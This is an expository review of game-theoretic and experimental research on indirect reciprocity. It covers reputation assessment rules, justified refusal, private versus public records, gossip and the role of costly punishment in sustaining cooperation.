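Staying is the rule that tolerates the most error. Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2017) proposed it in *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity*. Under this rule, observers don't judge a donor whose recipient is bad, so the donor's standing stays the same whether or not the donor helps. A bad donor who meets a bad recipient can't regain good standing in that encounter, so bad standing lasts longer and agents have more reason to avoid it. If observers assign one label in twenty wrongly and make no other errors, the benefit of help has to be 1.11 times what the donor gives up under simple standing or stern judging, but only 1.06 times under Staying. However, an agent mistakenly labelled bad may also wait longer to regain good standing.

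These results assume that everybody accepts one public record of standings. If observers each form their own opinions, they can disagree about whether a refusal was justified, which creates further problems.

### Refusing to contribute in a group

A refusal in the donation game affects one person, but a member of a public goods game can't withhold a contribution from a free rider without withholding it from everyone else too. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, worked out which rules can sustain cooperation under this constraint.

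In their main model, random groups of three play a public goods game in which each member can contribute 1. Observers judge each member by what it did, its own standing and how many of its two co-players are good. This makes 12 situations to judge and 6 in which a member has to choose an action, so there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 combinations of assessment rule and action rule. Wei and colleagues tested all of them, with each kind of error at 2 per cent. The number of stable combinations that support cooperation fell as they reduced the factor by which the pot multiplies contributions:

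| Multiplier | Stable cooperative combinations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 656 |
| 1.5 | 250 |
| 1.1 | 128 |
| 1.02 | 24 |

The 128 rules that survive at a multiplier of 1.1 also do best at higher multipliers, where their users earn more than 90 per cent of what they would earn if everyone always contributed. Wei and colleagues summarise their shared principle as "all good, help; one bad, halt". If both co-players are good, members should contribute, and observers condemn those who do not. If exactly one co-player is bad, a good member should hold back, and observers accept this. These requirements fix five of the twelve judgements, and the other seven can go either way, giving 2⁷ = 128 assessment rules, each with exactly one stable cooperative action rule. In groups of two, the same principle gives the leading eight.

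Agents need to hold back when even one co-player is bad. A rare free rider in a cooperative population nearly always meets good co-players, and if they held back only when all their co-players were bad, the free rider would continue to profit from their contributions. Groups with two bad members are so rare that it hardly matters how the rule treats them, which is why so many of the judgements can go either way.

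This way of refusing hurts innocent people. With a multiplier of 2, a member who holds back saves a third of a unit and deprives each co-player, including the good one, of two thirds. A member who fails to contribute by accident becomes bad, and both co-players in its next group then hold back, so one lapse eliminates three contributions. When observers wrongly label a member bad, two contributions are lost. At error rates of 2 per cent, these losses add up to roughly a tenth of the possible payoff. The loss should grow with group size, since one bad member stops more people from contributing. Wei and colleagues found that the principle also holds in groups of four, where it covers 2,048 assessment rules, but they did not search larger groups. The shunning model avoids this waste because its members keep contributing to the common pot and refuse the offender individually.

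Cooperation can also collapse in groups in a way that it cannot in pairs. In the pairwise game, the share of agents in good standing always settles at the same level for a given rule, however low it starts. In groups of three, 12 of the 128 combinations have two such levels, one where most agents are good and contribute, and another where almost everyone is bad and hardly anyone contributes. A population that falls below a tipping point between the two slides to the bad level, and may stay there even if the errors that caused the fall become rarer again.

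Under these 12 combinations, a bad agent can regain its standing only in a group with at least one good co-player, or in the strictest cases two. Such groups hardly ever form once good agents are scarce. The trap also requires observers to wrongly assign bad standing far more often than they wrongly assign good standing. Wei and colleagues found it with error rates of 5 per cent and 0.01 per cent respectively. When they varied the ratio for one combination, the second level disappeared once wrong bad labels were at most about 20 times as common as wrong good ones. Undeserved good labels make free riders harder to identify, but they also help a population escape the trap. A designer can avoid the trap by choosing one of the other 116 combinations, which let bad agents recover even when few good ones are left.

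### Do people accept justified refusals?

The early experiments suggested that they don't. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes one with eight groups of ten Swiss students. A donor could give up 2 francs to provide a recipient with 4, the same ratio as in the running example, and everybody could see the recipient's earlier decisions. The results of such studies fitted image scoring, but the experimenters had not designed the studies to distinguish it from standing.

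Milinski, Semmann and colleagues (2001), in *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, set out to do that with 23 groups of seven people. Behaviour differed strongly from what a standing rule predicts and was largely compatible with image scoring. Tateishi and Imada (2026), in *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, report in their review of the evidence that it made no difference whether players saw only a donor's past decisions or also the past decisions of the people the donor had dealt with. Milinski and colleagues suspected that keeping track of standing demands too much working memory. They also noticed that donors who turned down players who never gave were more generous to everyone else. That would make sense if these donors expected their refusals to count against them. (Two language models that Wei and colleagues asked to judge group situations also leaned toward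 image scoring.)

Later experiments made it easier to find out why someone had refused. Swakman, Molleman and colleagues (2016), in *Reputation-based cooperation*, had 160 people play for real money in groups of ten over 100 rounds. Helping cost the donor 200 points and gave the recipient 250. Donors saw the recipient's last three decisions, and in 12 of the 16 groups they could also look up what the recipient had known when making one of those decisions. The lookup was free in six groups and cost 5 points in the other six.

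Donors mostly asked about the reasons for refusals, which made up 62.5 per cent of requests when looking was free and 87.5 per cent when it cost points. They tended to help recipients who had refused a selfish person and to turn down those who had refused a helpful one. But the most common strategy considered only whether the recipient had helped, and people who used it helped 81 per cent of recipients whose visible record showed three gifts and 4 per cent of those with three refusals. Swakman and colleagues found only one person whose decisions clearly depended on whether a recipient's past help had gone to someone deserving. This fits simple standing better than stern judging, which would also penalise helping the undeserving.

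Other experiments in Tateishi and Imada's review give mixed evidence on whether people consider the context of earlier decisions. Bolton and colleagues (2005) found that people cooperated most when they could see this context, and that donors who had refused a bad recipient received more help than those who had refused a good one. Ule and colleagues (2009) let donors buy this information cheaply, but among players who helped selectively, about twice as many relied on past actions alone as also considered the context.

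These studies infer people's judgements from whom they help. Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani (2020), in *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity*, asked for the judgements directly. They ran three experiments with 200 people each. In one, a restaurant worker asks a colleague to take over a night shift. The worker either always covers for others or often skips shifts for selfish reasons, and the colleague agrees or refuses. The second experiment was about a neighbour who wants personal advice, and the third about a game of giving money. Participants rated the person who had agreed or refused on a scale from 3 to 15, with a midpoint of 9. The median ratings were:

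| What the donor did | Night shift | Personal advice | Giving game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good recipient | 13 | 13 | 11 |
| Helped a bad recipient | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Refused a bad recipient | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Refused a good recipient | 6 | 6 | 8 |

People rated refusing to help a bad recipient as neither good nor bad. The middle half of these ratings lay between 8 and 11 in every experiment, so the 9 is not an average of strong approval and strong disapproval. Yamamoto and colleagues point out that this differs from image scoring, which rates such a refusal as bad, and from simple standing and stern judging, which rate it as good.

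The donors in these scenarios had no reputation of their own, so a neutral rating could mean that refusing made them neutral or that it changed nothing. Yamamoto, Okada and Suzuki (2025), in *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity*, separated these possibilities with 1,850 responses to 18 versions of the night-shift story, in which both the donor and the recipient could have a good, neutral or bad reputation. Helping raised a donor's rating by one step, unless it was already good. Refusing usually lowered it by one step, unless it was already bad. But refusing a bad recipient left the donor's rating unchanged, whether it was good, neutral or bad.

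People let a good donor refuse a bad recipient without losing good standing, though they give no credit for refusing. Such a donor passes the refusal test because it stays good whether it helps or refuses. Donors with lower standing have a reason to help bad recipients, since helping raises their standing by one step and refusing does not.

This human rule supports cooperation less well than the leading eight do. In simulations by Yamamoto, Okada and Suzuki, recipients gained three times what donors gave up, and a small share of agents kept switching to random strategies. When 2 per cent of intended help failed and 2 per cent of agents switched, donors came to help everyone except bad recipients, and cooperation rose to nearly 100 per cent. When 5 per cent of help failed and 1 per cent of agents switched, most donors ended up helping only neutral recipients, and cooperation stayed at about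 a third. The simulations left out mistakes in judgement.

In Tateishi and Imada's own experiment, 604 people each rated 16 donors in a giving game. Participants again judged donors who had refused good recipients more harshly than donors who had refused bad ones. They did so whether the people in the scenario belonged to their own group or to another, although the groups were based only on a preference for paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Like those in both Yamamoto studies, the participants came from Japanese crowdsourcing sites, and people in other cultures may judge refusals differently. Ratings also cost nothing to give, so the Swakman experiment remains better evidence that people will spend money to help someone who refused for a good reason.

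People also differ more than the leading eight allow for, because those strategies assume a single assessment rule for everyone. *The Evolution of Morals under Indirect Reciprocity* reports that several strategies coexist in every stable cooperative population in its model, and that more than 75 per cent of laboratory participants used strategies the model predicts. The operator of a shared record can come closer to a shared rule by applying one centrally, and by storing each refusal with the recipient's standing at the time, so that nobody has to remember that standing or look it up separately.

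## Keeping judgements in agreement when observers make mistakes

Observers judge a refusal to be justified only if they share the donor's opinion of the recipient. They always do under public assessment, because all agents consult one record of standings. Under private assessment, each agent keeps its own record, so a single misreading can make two records differ.

Suppose Ada thinks Ben is in bad standing and refuses to help him. Carl thinks Ben is in good standing, so he marks Ada down for refusing, although she did exactly what the rule required. Carl may then refuse to help Ada, and anyone who still thinks well of her will mark him down in turn. When observers disagree like this, people who sanction others by refusing to help them risk losing help themselves.

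### How one mistake spreads

Take a group of four, Ada, Ben, Carl and Dina, who all think well of one another, except that Ada has misread something Ben did and now thinks he is bad. Nobody makes another mistake, and everyone sees everything. Each round pairs a random donor with a random recipient, so there are twelve equally likely pairings:

| Next encounter | Pairings out of 12 | Stern judging | Simple standing |
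|---|---|---|---|
| Ben helps anyone | 3 | Ada thinks well of Ben again | Ada thinks well of Ben again |
| Carl or Dina helps Ben | 2 | Ada thinks the helper is bad too | No change |
| Ada refuses Ben | 1 | The other three think Ada is bad | The other three think Ada is bad |
| Any other | 6 | No change | No change |

Under stern judging, the disagreement is as likely to spread as to disappear. Under simple standing, it is three times as likely to disappear, because Ada doesn't think worse of Carl or Dina for helping Ben. The difference grows with group size. Among 50 agents, 49 pairings would end the disagreement under either rule, while another 49 would spread it under stern judging but only one would under simple standing.

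Schmid (2021), in *Evolution of cooperation via (in)direct reciprocity under imperfect information*, examines whether and how quickly a group recovers from such a mistake. A group that uses simple standing always returns to full agreement, after roughly 50 rounds if it has 50 members. Under stern judging, a group of the same size takes about 175 rounds to recover, and one time in 50 it never does, because Ada and the rest of the group permanently regard each other as bad. In a group of four, this happens one time in four.

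Real groups would rarely get that long to recover. If each of 50 observers misreads one action in a hundred, a new mistake occurs every second round on average. Under stern judging, the disagreements accumulate until half the population thinks well of any given agent and the other half does not. An observer's opinion of the recipient then matches the donor's only half the time, so donors who follow the rule win approval half the time, which maintains the split. Agents that never help win approval just as often, because half the observers think the recipient deserved the refusal, so they receive as much help as anyone else.

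Morsky, Plotkin and Akçay (2024) proved in *Convergence of reputations under indirect reciprocity* that the share of good opinions under stern judging converges to a single stable level, even when observers start in full agreement.

### The leading eight with private records

*Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) tested all of the leading eight in simulations. Observers missed one interaction in ten and misread one in twenty of those they saw. The first two columns below describe populations with equal numbers of rule users, agents that always help and agents that never help (defectors). For the last column, 50 players could switch among these three strategies by copying those who earned more, and help was worth five times its cost.

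| Rule | Users' good opinions of each other | Users' good opinions of defectors | Share of time the rule prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, Standing | 88% | 8% | 30% |
| L2, Consistent Standing | 57% | 10% | 89% |
| L3, Simple Standing | 90% | 31% | under 1% |
| L4 | 87% | 31% | under 1% |
| L5 | 65% | 42% | under 1% |
| L6, Stern Judging | 50% | 50% | under 1% |
| L7, Staying | 86% | 5% | 24% |
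| L8, Judging | 0% | 0% | 50% |

L3 to L6 do badly because they approve of a bad donor who refuses a bad recipient, so defectors can earn a good reputation by refusing each other. This gets easier as their numbers grow. Standing and Staying avoid that weakness, but agents that always help can displace them, and defectors then displace the helpers. Judging survives only because its users think everyone is bad and so never help, just as defectors do.

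Consistent Standing is the only rule that withstood both rivals. But even when all agents use it and see every interaction, they help less than 70 per cent of the time once they misread more than one action in twenty. A variant that differs from it in a single judgement can also displace it.

Simple standing does better in Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023), *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*. They calculated how opinions settle in a large population and tested 16 rules against one another, all of which use only the donor's action and the recipient's standing. Stern judging was never stable, however rare the mistakes. Simple standing was stable over a range of benefits, and its users helped each other about 96 per cent of the time when observers assigned 2 per cent of labels wrongly.

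Fujimoto and Ohtsuki attribute the conflict to a difference in research questions. They tested for evolutionary stability, while Hilbe and colleagues asked how often each strategy takes over when chance also plays a part, which includes recovering from a population of defectors. Simple standing may be able to defend existing cooperation but be poor at rebuilding it.

*Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (2023), a follow-up by the same two researchers, traced the level and stability of cooperation under all eight rules to particular judgements within them. The table above suggests that one of these is approving of a good donor who helps a bad recipient. The four rules that approve (L1, L3, L4 and L7) are also the four whose users mostly think well of each other. Under these rules, observers who disagree about the recipient can still agree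 about a good donor who helps.

### How much agreement refusal needs

The helping test and the refusal test for a workable rule assumed that donor and observer agree about the recipient. Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, worked out what happens when they may not. Let s be the probability that an observer thinks well of a recipient whom the donor also thinks well of. Let d be the probability that an observer thinks well of a recipient whom the donor thinks bad. Full agreement means that s is 1 and d is 0. If good standing is again worth b, and if we ignore errors in the new judgement itself, their conditions become:

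| | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|
| Helping a recipient the donor thinks good pays if | s > c/b | s > (1 + c/b)/2 |
| Refusing a recipient the donor thinks bad pays if | d < c/b | d < (1 + c/b)/2 |

With b = 2 and c = 1, the threshold is one half for simple standing and three quarters for stern judging.

If opinions are independent, the donor's opinion carries no information about the observer's, so s and d are equal and cannot lie on opposite sides of the threshold. A donor then does best by helping everyone or by helping no one, except at the threshold itself, where all strategies earn the same. Murase and Hilbe proved that no cooperative rule is evolutionarily stable in this situation, which arises when each interaction has a single witness who tells nobody else.

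Opinions agree more when everybody watches the same events, but mistakes still limit the agreement. Under simple standing with rare mistakes, about half of all bad opinions are one observer's private error, and the other half concern agents whom nearly everyone thinks bad. This makes d about one half, so refusing to help is worthwhile only if the ratio of help's benefit to its cost is below two. Above that ratio, an agent that helps everyone does better, because refusing saves less than the agent loses when observers who disagree withdraw their approval. The running example is at this threshold, and the simulations by Hilbe and colleagues use a ratio of five, which is far above it.

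Fujimoto and Ohtsuki found a wider stable range, which included a ratio of three when observers got one label in ten wrong. The most lenient rival in their model also mislabels people, so it refuses to help some of them. It therefore gains less from its leniency.

### Bringing private opinions together

Gossip is the most familiar way to reduce disagreement. In a model by Kawakatsu and colleagues, which Murase and Hilbe analyse, agents talk between rounds of observation, and one agent's opinion of a third party replaces another's. If h is the share of good opinions and τ measures how long the gossip lasts, then

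1 − s = (1 − h)e^(−τ).

The factor e^(−τ) is the fraction of disagreement that remains, compared with independent opinions. For a population that uses stern judging and assigns 2 per cent of labels wrongly, the equations give these results:

| Disagreement that gossip removes | How often donors help |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 27% | 67% |
| 63% | 94% |
| 95% | 98% |

Stern judging fails completely without gossip, but a moderate amount can make it stable. If the recipient of help gains twice what the helper gives up, gossip has to remove just over 27 per cent of the disagreement. But agents in this model copy whatever opinion they hear, so gossip makes them agree without making their judgements more accurate. Gossip also takes time and depends on honest speakers.

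Carl could instead judge Ada from her own point of view. If she believed Ben was bad, she was justified in refusing, given what she knew. Kessinger and Plotkin (2024), in *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation*, credit Radzvilavicius and colleagues (2019) with showing that such perspective-taking can produce enough agreement, but add that it can be mentally demanding. Carl has to find out what Ada thought of Ben, and a free rider has a reason to claim that it thought everyone was bad.

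More forgiveness works well between pairs of agents who meet repeatedly, but Schmid reports that it fails when observers judge reputations privately. When observers sometimes gave a good label where their rule required a bad one, cooperation fell under all eight rules, because each private act of forgiveness created a new disagreement. Occasionally helping recipients in bad standing did less damage and sometimes raised cooperation slightly, but the rules still failed to spread.

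Graded scores make mistakes less damaging, because one misread action rarely changes an observer's overall opinion of an agent. Each observer keeps a score for every other agent, raises or lowers it after each observation, and treats the agent as good if the score reaches a threshold. Schmid found that four of the leading eight rules could spread and sustain high cooperation this way even when mistakes were common, and later published the result with colleagues in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (2023). The successful rules did not make it too easy for bad agents to regain good standing.

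Observers who use graded scores have to remember more and see each agent several times. Scores can't fully replace shared information, since Murase and Hilbe's result about independent opinions applies to graded scores too.

### One verdict for everyone

A public body can remove disagreement entirely by broadcasting a verdict that everyone adopts. Radzvilavicius and colleagues proposed one in 2021, and Kessinger and Plotkin build on their design. The body has Q observers and broadcasts that a donor is good if at least q of them approve, and bad otherwise. If a single observer errs one time in ten, the earlier condition for public records requires help to be worth only 1.25 times its cost under stern judging, whereas no benefit is large enough under private assessment.

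Adding observers reduces errors only if the threshold is suitable. The table below assumes that all observers judge the same action and that each errs independently one time in ten. The last column applies the helping test to the resulting error rates.

| Observers (Q) | Approvals needed (q) | Good conduct declared bad | Bad conduct declared good | Minimum b/c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 10% | 1.25 |
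| 3 | 1 | 0.1% | 27.1% | 1.37 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.8% | 2.8% | 1.06 |
| 3 | 3 | 27.1% | 0.1% | 1.37 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.02 |

Three observers who decide by majority do much better than one, but three do worse than one if approval must be unanimous or needs only a single vote. These last two thresholds require the same minimum benefit. If everyone follows the rule, however, the lenient threshold leaves almost all agents in good standing, while the strict one wrongly excludes more than a quarter of them. A lenient threshold is therefore safer where most agents behave well, and a strict one makes more sense where helping a single bad agent would do great harm.

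Extra observers also have to be paid, and they add little if their errors are not independent. For example, five observers who rely on the same faulty log will all make the same mistake.

Whether the body publishes a verdict or an average also matters. In *Making public reputation out of private assessments*, Mun, Le and Baek (2024) modelled agents who pool their opinions into a rating between 0 and 1 and, under most of the rules, help in proportion to the recipient's rating. Suppose everyone's rating slips from 1 to 0.9 under stern judging. Donors then give nine tenths of full help to recipients rated 0.9, and the formula for stern judging rates this conduct at 0.82. Ratings then fall to 0.70, 0.58 and 0.51 before settling at 0.5. Under simple standing, they instead rise from 0.9 to 0.91, then 0.92, and gradually return to 1.

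In this model, cooperation withstood errors only under the four rules under which it is good for a good donor to help a bad recipient. An operator who wants to use stern judging should therefore turn the pooled opinions into a verdict of good or bad before publishing them.

A reputation ledger that all agents share works like such a body. If it wrongly lists Ben as bad, donors who refuse him keep their good standing, because observers read the same entry. With private records, the mistake would spread from Ben to the people who refuse him.

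In a population of 50 with private records, Ben loses the help of one of his 49 potential donors when one observer makes an error, whereas an error in the ledger loses him the help of all 49 until the next verdict. If private observers and the ledger err equally often, Ben loses the same amount of help on average from the original errors, but the ledger concentrates the loss in periods when nobody will help him. With the ledger, nobody has a separate record that might reveal the error.

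Under simple standing or stern judging, Ben can regain good standing by helping someone in good standing, provided the ledger records the help correctly. It probably will if its errors are random. But if it consistently misrecords the kind of help Ben gives, he stays in bad standing however often he helps, and every refusal to help him counts as justified. The operator can make such errors easier to find by storing the evidence behind each verdict, so that observers who were not involved in the original decision can judge the action again.

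## Deciding whether costly punishment is still needed

A donor who refuses to help an offender deprives them only of b. This deters offences as long as offenders usually lose the help, but some escape because of errors and missing information. A group can make the loss larger by having donors give up α to take β away from anyone in bad standing, instead of only refusing help. Donors avoid this extra loss when they only refuse, so punishment makes sense only where refusal fails and cooperation is worth more than the punishment destroys.

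### A narrow range for punishment

In *Indirect reciprocity provides only a narrow margin of efficiency for costly punishment* (2009), Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak worked out when costly punishment is still needed. Donors in their model can help, refuse or punish. Observers judge each of these three actions as good or bad toward two kinds of recipient, so there are six situations and 2⁶ = 64 possible assessment rules. They paired each assessment rule with nine action rules and looked for combinations that are evolutionarily stable and produce full cooperation when nobody makes mistakes.

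Only two action rules passed. Under a refusal norm, donors help good recipients and refuse bad ones. This is stable if

(1 − 2μ)b > c,

where μ is again the probability that observers assign the wrong label. Under a punishment norm, donors help good recipients and punish bad ones. An agent in bad standing then misses b and also loses β, so good standing is worth more, and the norm is stable if (1 − 2μ)(b + β) exceeds both c and α.

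Take b = 2 and c = 1 as before, and let a donor pay 0.5 to take 2 from an offender. The refusal norm then breaks down once observers get 25 per cent of labels wrong, while the punishment norm survives up to 37.5 per cent. But wrong labels also put innocent agents in bad standing, and donors punish them too. The average agent's payoff, counting one turn as donor and one as recipient, is (1 − μ)(b − c) under the refusal norm. The punishment norm subtracts μ(α + β) from that:

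| Labels assigned wrongly | Refusal norm | Punishment norm | Nobody ever helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 27% | Not stable | 0.06 | 0 |
| 30% | Not stable | −0.05 | 0 |

Wherever both norms are stable, the refusal norm yields a higher payoff. The punishment norm is the best choice only when observers get between 25 and about 28.6 per cent of labels wrong. Above that range, the population would be better off if nobody helped anyone. Harsher punishment doesn't widen the range, because it also does more harm to people who are wrongly labelled. If punishment takes 2.5 from its target instead of 2, the range disappears.

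A population can still get stuck with the less efficient norm. When Ohtsuki and colleagues simulated two groups, one with each norm, and let members move to whichever group earned more, the more efficient norm quickly took over. They concede that an inefficient norm may last a long time without such movement.

### Unseen actions and unknown standing

These results assume that observers see every action and that donors know every recipient's standing. Kim and Murase (2025) relaxed these assumptions separately in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* and got very different answers.

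The first case is a population that sees only one action in ten. A donor keeps its old standing when nobody sees what it did, so a label lasts ten times as long as it would if observers saw everything. Good standing is therefore worth 10b, or 20 in the running example. Refusing a good recipient has a one-in-ten chance of forfeiting it, so the expected loss is 2, the same as under full observation. The results of the helping and refusal tests do not depend on the rate of observation, and neither does the level of cooperation.

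Kim and Murase attach two conditions to this. Agents must stay long enough for others to see them help, because an agent in bad standing who will leave before then has no reason to help. The record must also be public. When records are private, fewer observations make opinions diverge, which undermines refusal as described above.

Missing information does more damage when it concerns the recipient. Let q be the probability that people know a recipient's standing. If they don't know it, the norm tells the donor to help, and observers take good standing away from a donor who refuses. (A norm that turned away everyone unknown would lose a share 1 − q of all help even if every agent behaved perfectly.)

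As in the simple model of the donation game, an agent that refuses still gets help from donors who don't know its standing, so cooperation again needs q > c/b. Written as a requirement on the value of help, this is

b/c > 1/q.

If the operator of a shared record lets old entries expire, agents whose recent actions went unseen end up with unknown standing, which raises the benefit that help must bring. Keeping each agent's last known standing until someone observes that agent again avoids this, at least where agents stay long enough to redeem themselves.

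### A case that refusal cannot hold

Let q be 0.4, with b = 2 and c = 1. Help is worth twice its cost, but the refusal norm needs 2.5 times. The table compares what a donor can expect from helping and from refusing a good recipient, when donors punish at the same prices as above:

| | Refusal norm | Punishment norm |
|---|---|---|
| Donor helps | 2 − 1 = 1 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Donor refuses | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 | 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4 |

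Under the refusal norm, a donor gains 0.2 by refusing to help, so cooperation breaks down. Under the punishment norm, a donor who refuses loses 0.6, because the next donor has a 40 per cent chance of recognising the offender and will then take 2 as well as refusing help. In general, a punishment norm can sustain cooperation if q(b + β) exceeds both c and α. With these values, q only has to exceed one quarter.

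The rescue requires very little punishment, because Kim and Murase assume that wrong labels are extremely rare. Nearly everyone then helps and stays in good standing, and donors give strangers the benefit of the doubt, which Kim and Murase compare to the legal presumption of innocence. Donors therefore hardly ever have anyone to punish. The model also assumes that donors and observers always agree on whether a recipient's standing is known, which Kim and Murase call a strong idealisation. If an observer knew that Ben was good and the donor did not, for example, the two could judge the same action by different parts of the rule.

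### Punishing has to earn good standing

A donor who meets a known offender can punish, which lowers the donor's own payoff by 0.5, or refuse to help, which leaves it unchanged. If both choices leave the donor in good standing, it will refuse. Once most donors do that, second-order free riding has returned, and offenders face only the loss of help, which was already too weak to deter them.

Observers therefore have to give good standing to a donor who punishes an offender and bad standing to one who only refuses to help. In the example, the donor then gives up 0.5 to keep a standing worth q(b + β) = 1.6. This norm removes justified refusal, which had let donors shun offenders without losing standing.

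Ohtsuki and colleagues state the general principle that any departure from the prescribed action must lead to bad standing if it costs less than the action itself. So when punishing costs less than helping, observers must condemn donors who punish good recipients, or donors could stay in good standing by punishing these recipients instead of helping them. When punishing costs more than helping, observers must condemn donors who help offenders, since helping would otherwise be a cheaper way to stay in good standing than punishing.

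This also answers Henrich and Boyd's objection that punishing non-punishers only moves the problem up a level. A donor who doesn't punish an offender becomes an offender, and the next donor must punish that donor or lose good standing too. The same rule applies to every later donor, so no level needs its own sanction. But the arrangement depends heavily on the assessment rule. In the 2009 model, four of the 64 rules support the refusal norm if punishing costs less than helping, and eight do if it costs more. Only two support the punishment norm in either case.

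### Refusals that pass for help

Offenders have good reason to hide what they do. For example, a supplier can deliver something useless and call it help, and observers may believe it. *Costly punishment sustains indirect reciprocity under low defection detectability* (Murase, 2024) added this possibility to the 2009 model. If f is again the probability that observers mistake a refusal for help, the refusal norm requires (1 − 2μ)(1 − f)b > c. For the punishment norm, b + β again replaces b, and (1 − 2μ)(b + β) must also exceed α.

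Wrong labels and disguised refusals weaken deterrence equally in these formulas, yet they have very different effects on whether punishment is worth using. Compare two populations with the same prices as before:

| | Many wrong labels | Many disguised refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Labels assigned wrongly (μ) | 27.5% | 5% |
| Refusals that pass for help (f) | 0% | 50% |
| (1 − 2μ)(1 − f) | 0.45 | 0.45 |
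| Refusal norm: must exceed 1 | 0.9, fails | 0.9, fails |
| Punishment norm: must exceed 1 | 1.8, holds | 1.8, holds |
| Average payoff under the punishment norm | 0.04 | 0.83 |

In the population on the left, more than a quarter of agents are in bad standing at any time through no fault of their own, and fines use up almost all the gains from cooperation. On the right, the additional errors only give offenders good standing they don't deserve, without harming anyone who helps, and few donors refuse to help once the norm is in place. A severe penalty can therefore make up for a low chance of detection without much waste.

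The assessment rule affects how often donors help even if they never punish. Under stern judging, donors lose good standing for helping a bad recipient, so a donor who rightly refuses to help one also loses it if observers mistake the refusal for help. When 5 per cent of labels are wrong and observers mistake 40 per cent of refusals for help, donors help 92 per cent of the time under stern judging and 95 per cent under simple standing.

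Kim and Murase put these results together with earlier ones on other errors:

| What goes wrong | Benefit-to-cost ratio required | Does punishment help? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody sees the action, and the old standing remains | Unchanged | Not needed |
| Nobody knows the recipient's standing | Higher | Yes |
| Observers assign the wrong label | Higher | No |
| A donor means to help but fails | Higher | No |
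| A refusal passes for help | Higher | Yes |

Punishment helps when errors let offenders escape, but does harm when errors put cooperative agents in bad standing. Ambrus and Greiner (2011), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, found a similar pattern in an experiment where groups of people played a long series of public goods games. More severe punishment raised both contributions and net payoffs when players could see accurately what others had contributed. When they couldn't, a standard punishment option significantly lowered net payoffs, even in the long run.

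All these models use a public record. Murase suspects that punishment could be especially useful with private records, because it looks different from free riding, while observers can easily mistake a justified refusal for selfishness. Nobody has yet shown this in a model of the kind he describes, and private records also produce the wrong labels that make punishment costly.

### What people do when they have both

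Wu, Balliet and Van Lange (2016), in *Gossip Versus Punishment*, compared the two sanctions directly with 265 Americans online. In each of four rounds, participants joined a new group of four, received 10 points and chose how many to put into a pool that doubled and paid out equally. Some could send notes about group members to those members' next partners. Some could spend a point to take three from someone else. Others could do both or neither. Total earnings, calculated from the reported averages and differences, were roughly as follows (40 if nobody contributes, 80 if everyone contributes everything):

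| | No punishment | Punishment |
|---|---|---|
| No gossip | 63.3 | 48.5 |
| Gossip | 66.7 | 61.8 |

Punishment reduced people's earnings, and gossip made up for most of the loss. The option to gossip raised the average contribution from 6.4 to 7.4 points, a marginally significant effect (p = 0.051). Punishment raised it from 6.6 to 7.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who had been able to gossip were also more generous in a later trust game without gossip. They sent strangers 7.9 of their 10 points and returned 40 per cent of what they received, compared with 6.4 points and 32 per cent among the rest.

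However, the design favoured gossip, since sending a note cost nothing. Punishment also had little time to work in four rounds, and its effect on contributions seemed to be growing in the last two. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* cites evidence that groups need many interactions to recover what punishment costs them.

Bettina Rockenbach and Manfred Milinski divided students at the University of Erfurt into groups of eight to play 20 rounds of a public goods game. Before every round, players in one experiment chose between a setting with reputation alone and one with both reputation and punishment. In the other experiment, they chose between punishment alone and neither. Reputation worked through added rounds of a helping game, which Sigmund describes in *Punish or perish?*.

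About 70 per cent of players initially avoided punishment in both experiments, according to the Max Planck Society's *When reputation matters, punishment may be reduced to the extreme cases* (2006). MaxPlanckResearch's *Egoism May Facilitate Cooperation* (2008) reports that Rockenbach and Milinski had expected punishment to die out where reputation was available. Instead, more and more players moved to the setting that had both punishment and reputation. They punished about a third as much as players who had only punishment, but they punished the worst free riders more severely and contributed the most of any group.

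This result fits the theory in one respect, since reputation replaced most of the punishment. It is harder to reconcile with the claim that refusal alone is more efficient whenever it works. But players chose their own setting, so the best-performing one may have done well because the most cooperative people chose it.

The experiment in *Indirect Punishment and Generosity towards Strangers* (Ule, Schram and colleagues, 2009) came closest to the theoretical models. In it, 140 people played a donation game in groups of ten for 100 rounds. A donor could pay 200 francs of experimental money to give the recipient 250, pay 50 to "hurt" the recipient, or do nothing. In eight groups, hurting took 250 francs from the recipient, while in the other six it was symbolic and took nothing.

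Harmful punishment barely changed how often people helped (61.2 per cent of the time, against 60.0 with symbolic punishment), and donors used it in only 3.4 per cent of their decisions. But it changed who did well. These are average earnings in francs per round:

| Strategy | Symbolic punishment | Harmful punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Never helps | 23.7 | 6.2 |
| Helps only now and then, to protect its own record | 17.6 | 14.2 |
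| Helps the helpful, judging by past actions alone | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Helps the helpful, and considers the context of past actions | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Helps everyone | 4.8 | 7.5 |
| Punishes the unhelpful, judging by past actions alone | – | −5.4 |
| Punishes the unhelpful, and considers the context | – | 6.4 |

Help was worth only 1.25 times its cost in this game. By the formula above, refusal deters people who never help only if they lose help more than 80 per cent of the time, and donors were evidently not that strict. Harmful punishment supplied the rest of the deterrent. Donors hurt people who never helped about one time in eight, taking 250 francs each time. This comes to some 16 francs per round, nearly the whole difference between 23.7 and 6.2. The evidence is suggestive at best, since with so few groups the advantage of those who helped selectively over those who did not falls just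 short of significance (p = 0.068).

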